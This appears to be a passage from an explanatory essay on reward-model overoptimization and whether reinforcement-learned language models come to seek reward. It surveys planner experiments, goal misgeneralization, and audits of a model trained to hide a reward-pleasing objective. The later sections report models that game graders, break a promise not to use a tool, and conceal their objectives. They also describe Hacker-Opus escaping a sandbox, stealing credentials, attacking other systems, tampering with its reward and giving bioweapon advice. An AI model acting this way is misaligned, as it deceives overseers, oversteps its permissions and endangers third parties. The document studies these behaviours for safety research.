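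Held-out accuracy did not predict the planner's failures. The reward models ordered between 75 and 97 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, and the one trained on a person's drawer labels did best. In the recorded run with that model, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. With the model trained on the program's labels, the arm parked its hand in a corner of the workspace that appeared in no training clip but that the reward model scored highly. Someone who had read the labels would have thought the system was aiming to open the drawer.

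### Why accurate labels weren't enough

The reward model trained on human labels seems to have failed because of the pairs that were hardest to judge. For 55 of the 300 drawer pairs, the researcher couldn't tell which clip was better and recorded a tie. On the other pairs, the researcher's choices matched the true reward 97.6 per cent of the time. When Bakshi and Bose ordered the clips in all 300 pairs by true reward, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they left out 55 pairs at random. When they left out the 55 tied pairs instead, it never opened the drawer, even though the clips in the remaining pairs were all ordered correctly.

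These close pairs matter because the planner's 256 candidates are all variations on one plan. Knowing that an open drawer is better than a closed one is little help in choosing between two slightly different ways to reach for the handle. When the researchers later compared pairs of the planner's candidates, they called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties, but the planner still has to rank the candidates in them.

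Bakshi and Bose also measured the correlation between learned and true returns across the candidates. The reward model trained on 500 of the program's drawer labels had a held-out accuracy of 88 per cent, but the correlation was only 0.07. If the returns are normally distributed, the model ordered about 52 per cent of candidate pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Hopper's reward model showed the opposite pattern. Its scores had a correlation of 0.08 with the true reward on the labelled data, but 0.66 on the planner's candidates.

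Hard search didn't always achieve a high score, either. With the program's drawer labels, it raised the reward model's own rating of the whole run while the true return fell, as one would expect from a system that succeeds at the wrong goal. In the plate task, and with human labels, the reward model's rating of the run fell too. The researchers think the planner picks a plan whose score is too high by luck, carries out one action, and then switches to another lucky plan, so the whole run doesn't reach a high score even though each choice pursues one. Someone who had read the code might have predicted that the arm would end up somewhere the reward model rated highly, but this was true only with the program's drawer labels.

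Results were better in the window task, where hard search against a learned score raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of how many labels the researchers used. Random changes to the policy's plan did less damage there than in the other tasks, so choosing the better-scoring changes more than made up for that damage.

### How far to trust the score

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on how wrong the planner's expectations can be. They used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the derivations, code and writing, and say they reviewed all of it. The main result is short enough to check by hand.

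Suppose there are $N$ plans. Let $J_i$ be the true return of plan $i$, $\hat{J}_i$ its score, and $e_i = \hat{J}_i - J_i$ the error. Let $w_i$ be the plan's weight relative to an equal share, so that $w_i = 1$ for every plan means no search at all. Compared with choosing a plan at random, the true gain and the predicted gain from using the weights are

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,J_i \qquad\qquad \hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,\hat{J}_i$$

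Subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors:

$$\hat{\Delta} - \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,e_i$$

The numbers $w_i - 1$ add up to zero, so an error that is the same for every plan cancels out, and only the spread of the errors matters. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average product of two sets of numbers can't exceed the product of their root-mean-square sizes. It follows that

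$$|\hat{\Delta} - \Delta| \le \sigma_e \, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors across the plans, and $s$ measures how far the planner has moved from treating them equally. A planner that keeps the best $k$ plans and gives them equal weight has $w_i = N/k$ for those plans and 0 for the rest, which makes $s = \sqrt{N/k - 1}$.

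Suppose a reward model scores 256 plans, the scores are normally distributed, and the errors have a spread of 0.3 standard deviations of the score. If the returns are also normally distributed, the model would order about 90 per cent of the pairs of plans correctly. The guaranteed gain is the predicted gain minus the largest possible error.

| Plans kept | Predicted gain | Distance $s$ | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
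|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 2.83 | 15.97 | 4.79 | −2.0 |
| Best 16 | 1.95 | 3.87 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| Best 64 | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the single best plan has the highest predicted gain but could leave the planner two standard deviations worse off than choosing at random. Spreading the weight over the best 64 guarantees an improvement of about 0.75. (For a robot, the average of several good plans isn't always a good plan, but Bakshi and Bose found that averaging cost little in most tasks.)

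The guarantee of −2.0 describes the worst case, in which the reward model overrates the top plan by about 4.8 and scores the other 255 almost exactly right. If the errors were random and unrelated to quality, the top plan would still gain about 2.6. The measured results fall between these extremes. When given the true error spread, the most cautious rule did not lose in any of the 2,042 states tested. Standard hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations in its worst state. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to encounter such a state.

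If the errors vary as much as the scores do, the planner can't guarantee any gain. By the same inequality, the predicted gain is at most $s$ times the standard deviation of the scores, so the largest possible error is at least as big as the predicted gain.

### Which repairs worked

To use the bound, a developer needs to know how large the errors are. Bakshi and Bose estimated this by counting how many of 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates the reward model ordered correctly, and they made the planner search less when the share was low. When they used the true reward to judge the 100 pairs, the arm succeeded in every run and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the imitating policy's return. With the reward model trained on human labels, the planner did not search. This repair was the safest, but in the drawer and plate tasks the robot would have done even better by following the policy without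 planning.

The true reward isn't available on a real robot, so a person would have to judge the 100 pairs. When one of the researchers did this for a reward model trained on their own labels, the planner relied too heavily on the model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's judgements, it succeeded in all 10. Accounting for the many ties also fixed the problem with the first researcher's judgements. But the method can't detect a bias that the judge shares with the reward model, because their errors would match.

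Subtracting points where five reward models disagreed restored the drawer task to 10 successes out of 10 with the program's labels, but produced only 1 out of 10 with human labels. The five models made many of the same errors, and their disagreement sometimes understated the true error by a factor of 2.8.

Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. The researchers trained a first reward model on 250 ordinary pairs, let the planner search against it, and collected another 250 labels on the resulting runs. Hard search then opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised this to 10 of 10, with a return of 975, above the policy's 898. Christiano and colleagues had used much the same remedy in 2017. Collecting more ordinary labels was less reliable. With 2,000 of them, hard search was safe on the drawer task but still disastrous on the plate task.

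The networks were small, the tasks were simulated, most of the results come from 10 runs, and only the two researchers labelled the arm's behaviour. The problem also appeared with a reward model that worked from camera images instead of the robot's exact position. That model was 87 per cent accurate on held-out pairs, but hard search against it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs.

### When the world model is wrong

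Most planners outside a simulator must also learn to predict what will happen. Bakshi and Bose tested this by replacing the simulator with a learned world model in the drawer task. Hard search still got a return of 1,013 with the true reward, better than the policy's 898, but it got 650 with the learned score. In this task, then, the learned score caused most of the drop in performance.

The world model can also be the main problem. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* using a navigation task called Wall, in which the agent had to pass through a doorway to reach a place shown in a picture. The planner sampled 300 plans, kept the 30 that the world model predicted would end closest to the picture, sampled new plans around those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers carried out the planner's current plan to see whether it worked.

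The success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 per cent after 30, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In one example, the world model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of a wall.

Tian and colleagues traced the fault to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The world model learned from both, so it underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the planner favoured actions that were too large. After they corrected the positions and retrained the model, the success rate rose to 82 per cent.

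The planner can also be repaired without correcting the data. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates what actions would lead from one to the other. If the estimate doesn't match the planned actions, the plan is penalized. This raised success from 39 to 76 per cent. The check works because the planned actions can be compared with the states the world model predicts. A learned score is just a number, so no similar check is available for it.

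Longer searches didn't always do this much damage. Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost 14 to 68 per cent of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent.

Errors in a world model and a critic can also occur together. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a critic to estimate the number of steps to the goal. They compared it with measuring the distance between the world model's internal vectors for the predicted ending and the goal. This distance can mislead when two places are close together but separated by a wall. In a two-room task with a distant goal, a standard planner succeeded 13 per cent of the time using distance and 73 per cent using the critic. In a precise arm-reaching task, where distance already worked well, using the critic instead reduced success from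 80 to 63 per cent.

A planner trained against the critic and a fixed world model learned to exploit the world model. In a task that involved picking up a cube, the world model sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even though the grasp had missed, and the critic gave a good score to this false prediction. Retraining the world model on the planner's failed attempts raised success from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent, and from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with another world model, but didn't remove the problem entirely.

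It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone which network is at fault. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real world would rank them the other way round. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when there are enough policies to choose from, and that for any such pair, some faulty reward would produce the same wrong ranking even with a perfect world model. Someone who only saw a robot choose the worse policy therefore couldn't tell whether it had the wrong goal or the wrong predictions. An engineer with access to the planner can find out by replacing one network at a time.

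### Beating Go programs through their blind spots

The errors can persist even in a critic trained far more than these small networks. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, searches through possible moves with the help of a network that estimates who will win. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent won almost every game against versions of KataGo that play better than any human, although amateurs could beat the opponent easily. Its best-known attack is to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then slowly surround it. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save. People have since learned to beat KataGo with the same attack.

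Here the opponent found the flaw in KataGo's critic, whereas the robot planners found flaws in their own scores. KataGo's search still didn't protect it from the critic's mistake. More search time made it lose less often, but it still lost some games.

Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs: training on positions from the known attack, training through repeated rounds against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

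The rules of Go define winning, so the developers could identify each loss as a mistake and train on it. Even with this feedback, the flaw was hard to remove. Developers would have no final score to check a critic trained to recognise good treatment of people.

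## Does a model trained on a reward model's scores pursue those scores?

A planner chooses actions by its critic's score, but a chatbot trained with RLHF no longer uses its reward model after training. An observer who could list everything that raises or lowers the reward model's score would know what training rewarded, but not what the chatbot is aiming at, because training rewards a high-scoring answer regardless of why the chatbot wrote it.

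REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, makes this easy to see. After the policy writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the algorithm changes the policy's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, r(x, y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last factor is the direction of change in the weights that makes this answer more probable, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The score $r$ only sets how far the weights move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if $r$ is negative. Two policies that write the same answer for different reasons get the same score. Proximal Policy Optimization adds refinements but uses the score in much the same way.

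### An agent that ran past the coin

Even when anyone can read how a reward is calculated, the reward may not determine which goal an agent learns. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The game's code automatically checks whether the player has reached the coin and gives the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it ran to the end of the level and often missed the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

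"Get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward on every training level, so nobody could have worked out from the rule which the agent would learn. Test results can also mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the coin on 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it on 55.50 per cent. The small difference could reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters rather than an attempt to get the coin.

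More varied training levels reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. They already knew which two goals they had to separate, whereas a chatbot's developers would first have to guess what else correlates with their reward model's scores.

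### Three reasons to cite a source

Suppose a reward model gives extra points to answers that cite sources, and after training the chatbot cites sources in most of its answers. Training may have produced a habit of citing, or a policy that pursues something correlated with the score, such as convincing the reader. Or the policy may pursue the score itself, and cite sources because it expects the grader to reward them. Chatbots of all three kinds would write much the same answers in training, but they would respond differently to new information.

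| What the policy learned | The reader finds citations unconvincing | The grader now penalizes citations |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of citing sources | Keeps citing | Keeps citing |
| To convince the reader | Stops citing | Keeps citing |
| To get a high score | Keeps citing | Stops citing |

A real chatbot could combine these, pursuing the score in some kinds of tasks and relying on habits in others. The mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models look like a habit, since they spread to conversations where the reward for them had never applied.

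### Why reward might not become the goal

People who worry about advanced AI have often assumed that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument against this. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For an agent rewarded for eating pizza, that means taking the reward and skipping the pizza. The argument can be set out in four steps:

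1. Reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to change the policy's weights. Nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes it something the policy values.
2. The change strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Training can't strengthen a way of thinking that never occurs.
3. Early in training, the policy knows nothing about the reward process. The computations that get strengthened are therefore about the task, such as recognising pizza and moving towards it.
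4. By the time the policy understands how it gets rewarded, it already has other goals, and these give it no reason to start valuing reward for its own sake.

People seem to develop in roughly this way. They care about their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, and many who know that a drug would be intensely rewarding still refuse it because of what it would do to their lives. The comparison is imperfect because people keep learning from rewards as long as they live. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* points out that in an agent whose training has ended, by contrast, learning what to aim for and acting on it are separate processes.

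The first two steps are hard to dispute because they more or less describe the algorithm. Turner later added a note limiting the argument to algorithms of this type, including REINFORCE and Proximal Policy Optimization. The argument does not cover a planner that searches for high-scoring actions.

Some researchers replied that the field already knew this. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper, had distinguished the objective used in training from any objective the trained system might have. A more serious objection is that long training should favour policies that pursue the score. If a policy understands its situation well, doing whatever will score highest earns it at least as much as doing the task, and more whenever the two differ, which is often the case with a learned reward model.

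One argument that a model won't necessarily pursue the scores is that training can only reinforce actions the model tries. A model that already aims to do the task may never try the actions that would show it how to get reward without doing the task. This argument holds only if reward is closely correlated with task performance early in training, which critics considered a very strong condition.

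Language models create a bigger problem for the third step. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have already been trained on text about reward models, reinforcement learning and AI systems that cheat. They can therefore produce thoughts about the grader from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those thoughts. Turner has since accepted this, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer by his definition. His argument shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but researchers need experiments to find out how common it is.

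### A model taught to please reward models

Researchers at Anthropic built a model that pursues reward model scores so that they could study it (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 reward model biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and scoring answers lower if they suggest seeing a doctor. They then trained the model on fabricated news articles, memos and paper abstracts that discussed these biases, many of them citing a fictional Oxford study. After this training, the model had learned about the biases but didn't yet act on them.

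They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning. The training signal simulated a reward model that had those 47 biases and whose scores were unaffected by the other five. If the policy had learned only habits, it would have exploited the 47 biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, but not the other five.

The model's use of the five untrained biases also rose substantially. One of these was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. The researchers also gave the model a set of news articles and asked about one of them. A different article in the set reported a newly discovered reward-model bias, such as a preference for blocks of computer code, and the model sometimes worked that bias into its answer. It did this less often when the article attributed a similar preference to, say,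 mathematicians, so it wasn't just following any suggestion it read. A version trained without the fake documents did this much less.

Marks and colleagues describe the model's objective as doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly. Their work is good evidence that a policy can pursue the score itself, and not only the behaviours that the score rewarded. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a policy, because the researchers designed every stage to produce one.

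The experiment also gives another reason why knowing the reward model isn't enough to predict what the policy will do. The simulated scorer gave no points for a stanza about the poem, so someone who understood the scorer completely would have had no reason to expect one. The policy pursued what it had read about reward models, which didn't match the scorer that had trained it.

### Four teams look for the objective

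Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal its objective, then asked four teams to investigate it. The teams didn't know what was wrong with the model, and had about three days to explain one odd behaviour, the self-referential poems, and to list others with the same cause. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the fictional biases.

| Team | Access | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours | Found the cause |
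|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | 14+ | 70+ | No |

On the first team, one researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which autoencoder features became active. One of these features led the team to the fake documents. The second team catalogued strange behaviours, found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject to exhibit one of them, and started its investigation from that feature.

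The third team wrote the opening words of the model's private notes and let the model continue them, hundreds of times. The continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the training data. The team had found the relevant training data slightly earlier by searching for a fictional person's name, but that probably wouldn't work in a real audit. They had permission to use the weights but only conversed with the model and searched the data.

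The fourth team identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. They noticed many odd things but couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that someone had trained the model to do each one separately. The other teams could see that the training examples didn't contain all the behaviours.

Access to the data seems to have mattered more than access to the weights. In a follow-up, Marks and colleagues found that ordinary semantic search could have found the same documents as the autoencoder feature the first team used, although autoencoders did better on some other queries. But the game was probably too easy for teams with data, because about 450 of the 4.5 million texts they received stated the biases explicitly. A real model's objective may come from thousands of examples that never state it.

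Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and published the result so that others could practise on it. They kept the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with Direct Preference Optimization. A language model counted how many of the biases each answer exploited, and the policy was trained to prefer answers with high counts. Like the original model, it also exploited biases that its training hadn't rewarded. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well to those biases. This fits the idea that comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers teaches a policy something about the scorer, although the two methods may differ in other ways.

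After the researchers trained the model to conceal its objective, questioning it almost never revealed that objective. They tried two techniques from the original study: having the model write the user's side of a conversation, and having it complete a third-person description of itself. These had revealed the original model's objective in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples respectively, but they almost never revealed the new model's.

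Looking inside the model was more promising. The researchers used an autoencoder that someone else had trained on ordinary Llama, and found one feature that was active when the model recommended a film for no reason, added pointless decimals or quoted a country's population. The feature was also active on the fake documents about reward models. We would expect a shared feature if these habits had a common cause. But the same feature responds to chemistry and technology in ordinary Llama, and the researchers didn't run a blind audit, so it isn't clear that an auditor would have recognised its importance.

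### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research looked for the same behaviour in a model not built to show it. The study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor on the finished product. To measure reward-seeking, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader and recorded how the models' behaviour changed.

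Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models suspect a test. In one case, a model decided to follow the user's preference rather than the grader's because it thought graders would reward this. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained models on thousands of invented documents, as Marks and colleagues had done.

Changing a single belief isn't enough either, because a model that learns the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it on the assumption that users like it too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that a fictional EU law required a particular style, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style.

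They solved this by setting two parties against each other. One copy of a model read that the grader $G$ rewards a feature $f$ while another party $D$, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. A second copy read the reverse. If $R$ is how often each copy's output has the feature, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G \text{ wants } f,\; D \text{ doesn't}) - R(D \text{ wants } f,\; G \text{ doesn't})$$

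A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests and three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or the EU. Gaps between pairs of parties that didn't include the grader changed little, so the growth can't be explained just by later checkpoints absorbing documents better.

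They then tested behavior more important than the use of quotation marks. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
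| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. When it learned that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise nearly every time. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent rate might have concluded that the model valued honesty. A second test, which involved falsifying records, showed a similar pattern.

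To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. They also tested two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. It was 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original.

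The o3 trend comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Training on documents could also change a model in other ways, and a small gap might only mean that the model failed to recall the documents. But these problems wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew so much between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

The results don't refute Turner's prediction, because neither test makes the model choose between getting the reward and doing the task. A program that uses the quotation marks the grader scores higher still does its job, and a model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task gets the reward and finishes the task. The study's definition also covers a model that satisfies the grader only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further changes to its weights.

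Evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Thinking about the grader therefore seems to have helped the model earn reward, though this alone doesn't make reward its goal.

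### A model trained on flawed tasks

Anthropic took a more direct approach in August 2026. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew could be cheated. They regard Hacker-Opus as a plausible picture of what ordinary training might produce if Anthropic hadn't worked to prevent cheating.

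Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

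Hacker-Opus appeared to behave well when there was no clear grader, or no harmful way to get a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the task at hand. They conclude that it seeks reward within each task, and that this would be very hard to detect with ordinary tests of behaviour.

Hacker-Opus resembles Turner's reward optimizer more than the other models described here do, because a model that tampers with a reward function can raise its reward without completing any task. But the researchers deliberately chose flawed environments, so Turner could reasonably argue that this wasn't ordinary training.

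Observers disagree about how far the finding applies to the chatbots people use. In *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that a model that always sought reward would waste huge amounts of time on strategies that worked in training but obviously can't work for a user, and that this doesn't match everyday experience. A commenter replied that nostalgebraist gives his own experience too much weight, and that others find current models considerably less trustworthy than he does.

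The blog Astral Codex Ten summarises nostalgebraist's explanation as a distinction between reflexes and goal-seeking. A chatbot may keep writing like an advertisement however often the user objects, because the style is a reflex that training rewarded. A model develops a long plan to break into a computer only when the plan serves a goal, and in most conversations it wouldn't. On this view, the same model could act from habit in conversation and pursue the score in graded tasks. This explanation fits Hacker-Opus well, but nobody has shown that it holds for models in general.

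The kind of grader may also affect how a model misbehaves. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from graders that use a rubric, which a model can only flatter or appeal to through their preferences. He suggests that models treat people more like the second kind, so their misbehaviour towards people is subtler.

Much of the evidence comes from graders other than ordinary reward models. Redwood's models learned to cheat on automated unit tests. The o3 checkpoints read documents describing an automatic code grader, and Astral Codex Ten describes Anthropic's flawed environments as automatically graded too. The audit used a simulated reward model, and its replication used a language model that counted biases. None of these experiments isolates the effect of an ordinary reward model fitted to human comparisons. A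 policy trained on one might pursue its score less, because a single number for general helpfulness is harder to anticipate than a test that passes or fails. It might also pursue the score in ways that are harder to notice.

### Working backwards from the policy

Instead of interpreting the reward model or questioning the finished policy, an observer can study how the policy changed during training. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe a system called Obj-Disco that does this. It tries to replace the reward model's score with a short list of objectives in plain English:

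$$r(x, y) \approx C\big(r_1(x, y), \dots, r_k(x, y)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ is a language model's rating of the answer on one objective, such as conciseness, and $C$ is a simple function that combines the ratings, for example a weighted sum. Obj-Disco builds the list one objective at a time:

1. It finds prompts where the current list does worst at predicting the scores.
2. It shows a language model how the policy's answers to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and asks it to describe the trend.
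3. It keeps the proposed objective that most reduces the remaining error.
4. It checks that several other language models, given only the description, rate answers in much the same way, and that the policy's average rating follows a smooth trend over training.

Chen and colleagues report that the lists captured more than 90 per cent of the behaviour of popular open reward models. The lists differed between reward models. Conciseness was prominent for one that judged summaries, and logic for one that judged code. In a case study on safety, Obj-Disco consistently found that training had also made the policy more willing to discuss illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected. A regression on a fixed set of features would have required someone to suspect this in advance.

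Obj-Disco examines answers that the policy wrote during training, so it describes the part of the reward model that shaped the policy. This is more useful for understanding the policy than a description of how the reward model scores random text. But a list of preferences that explains 90 per cent of the scores could still leave out a rare one, such as a preference for goblins.

The list also doesn't show why the policy does what it does. For the chatbot that cites sources, Obj-Disco would probably report "cites sources" whether the chatbot did so out of habit, to convince readers or to get a high score. Obj-Disco would probably also miss the self-referential poems of Anthropic's audited model, because it keeps an objective only if it helps to predict the reward, and how a poem ended didn't affect the simulated reward model's score. An auditor would have to look separately for behaviour that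 became more common during training even though the reward model gave no points for it.
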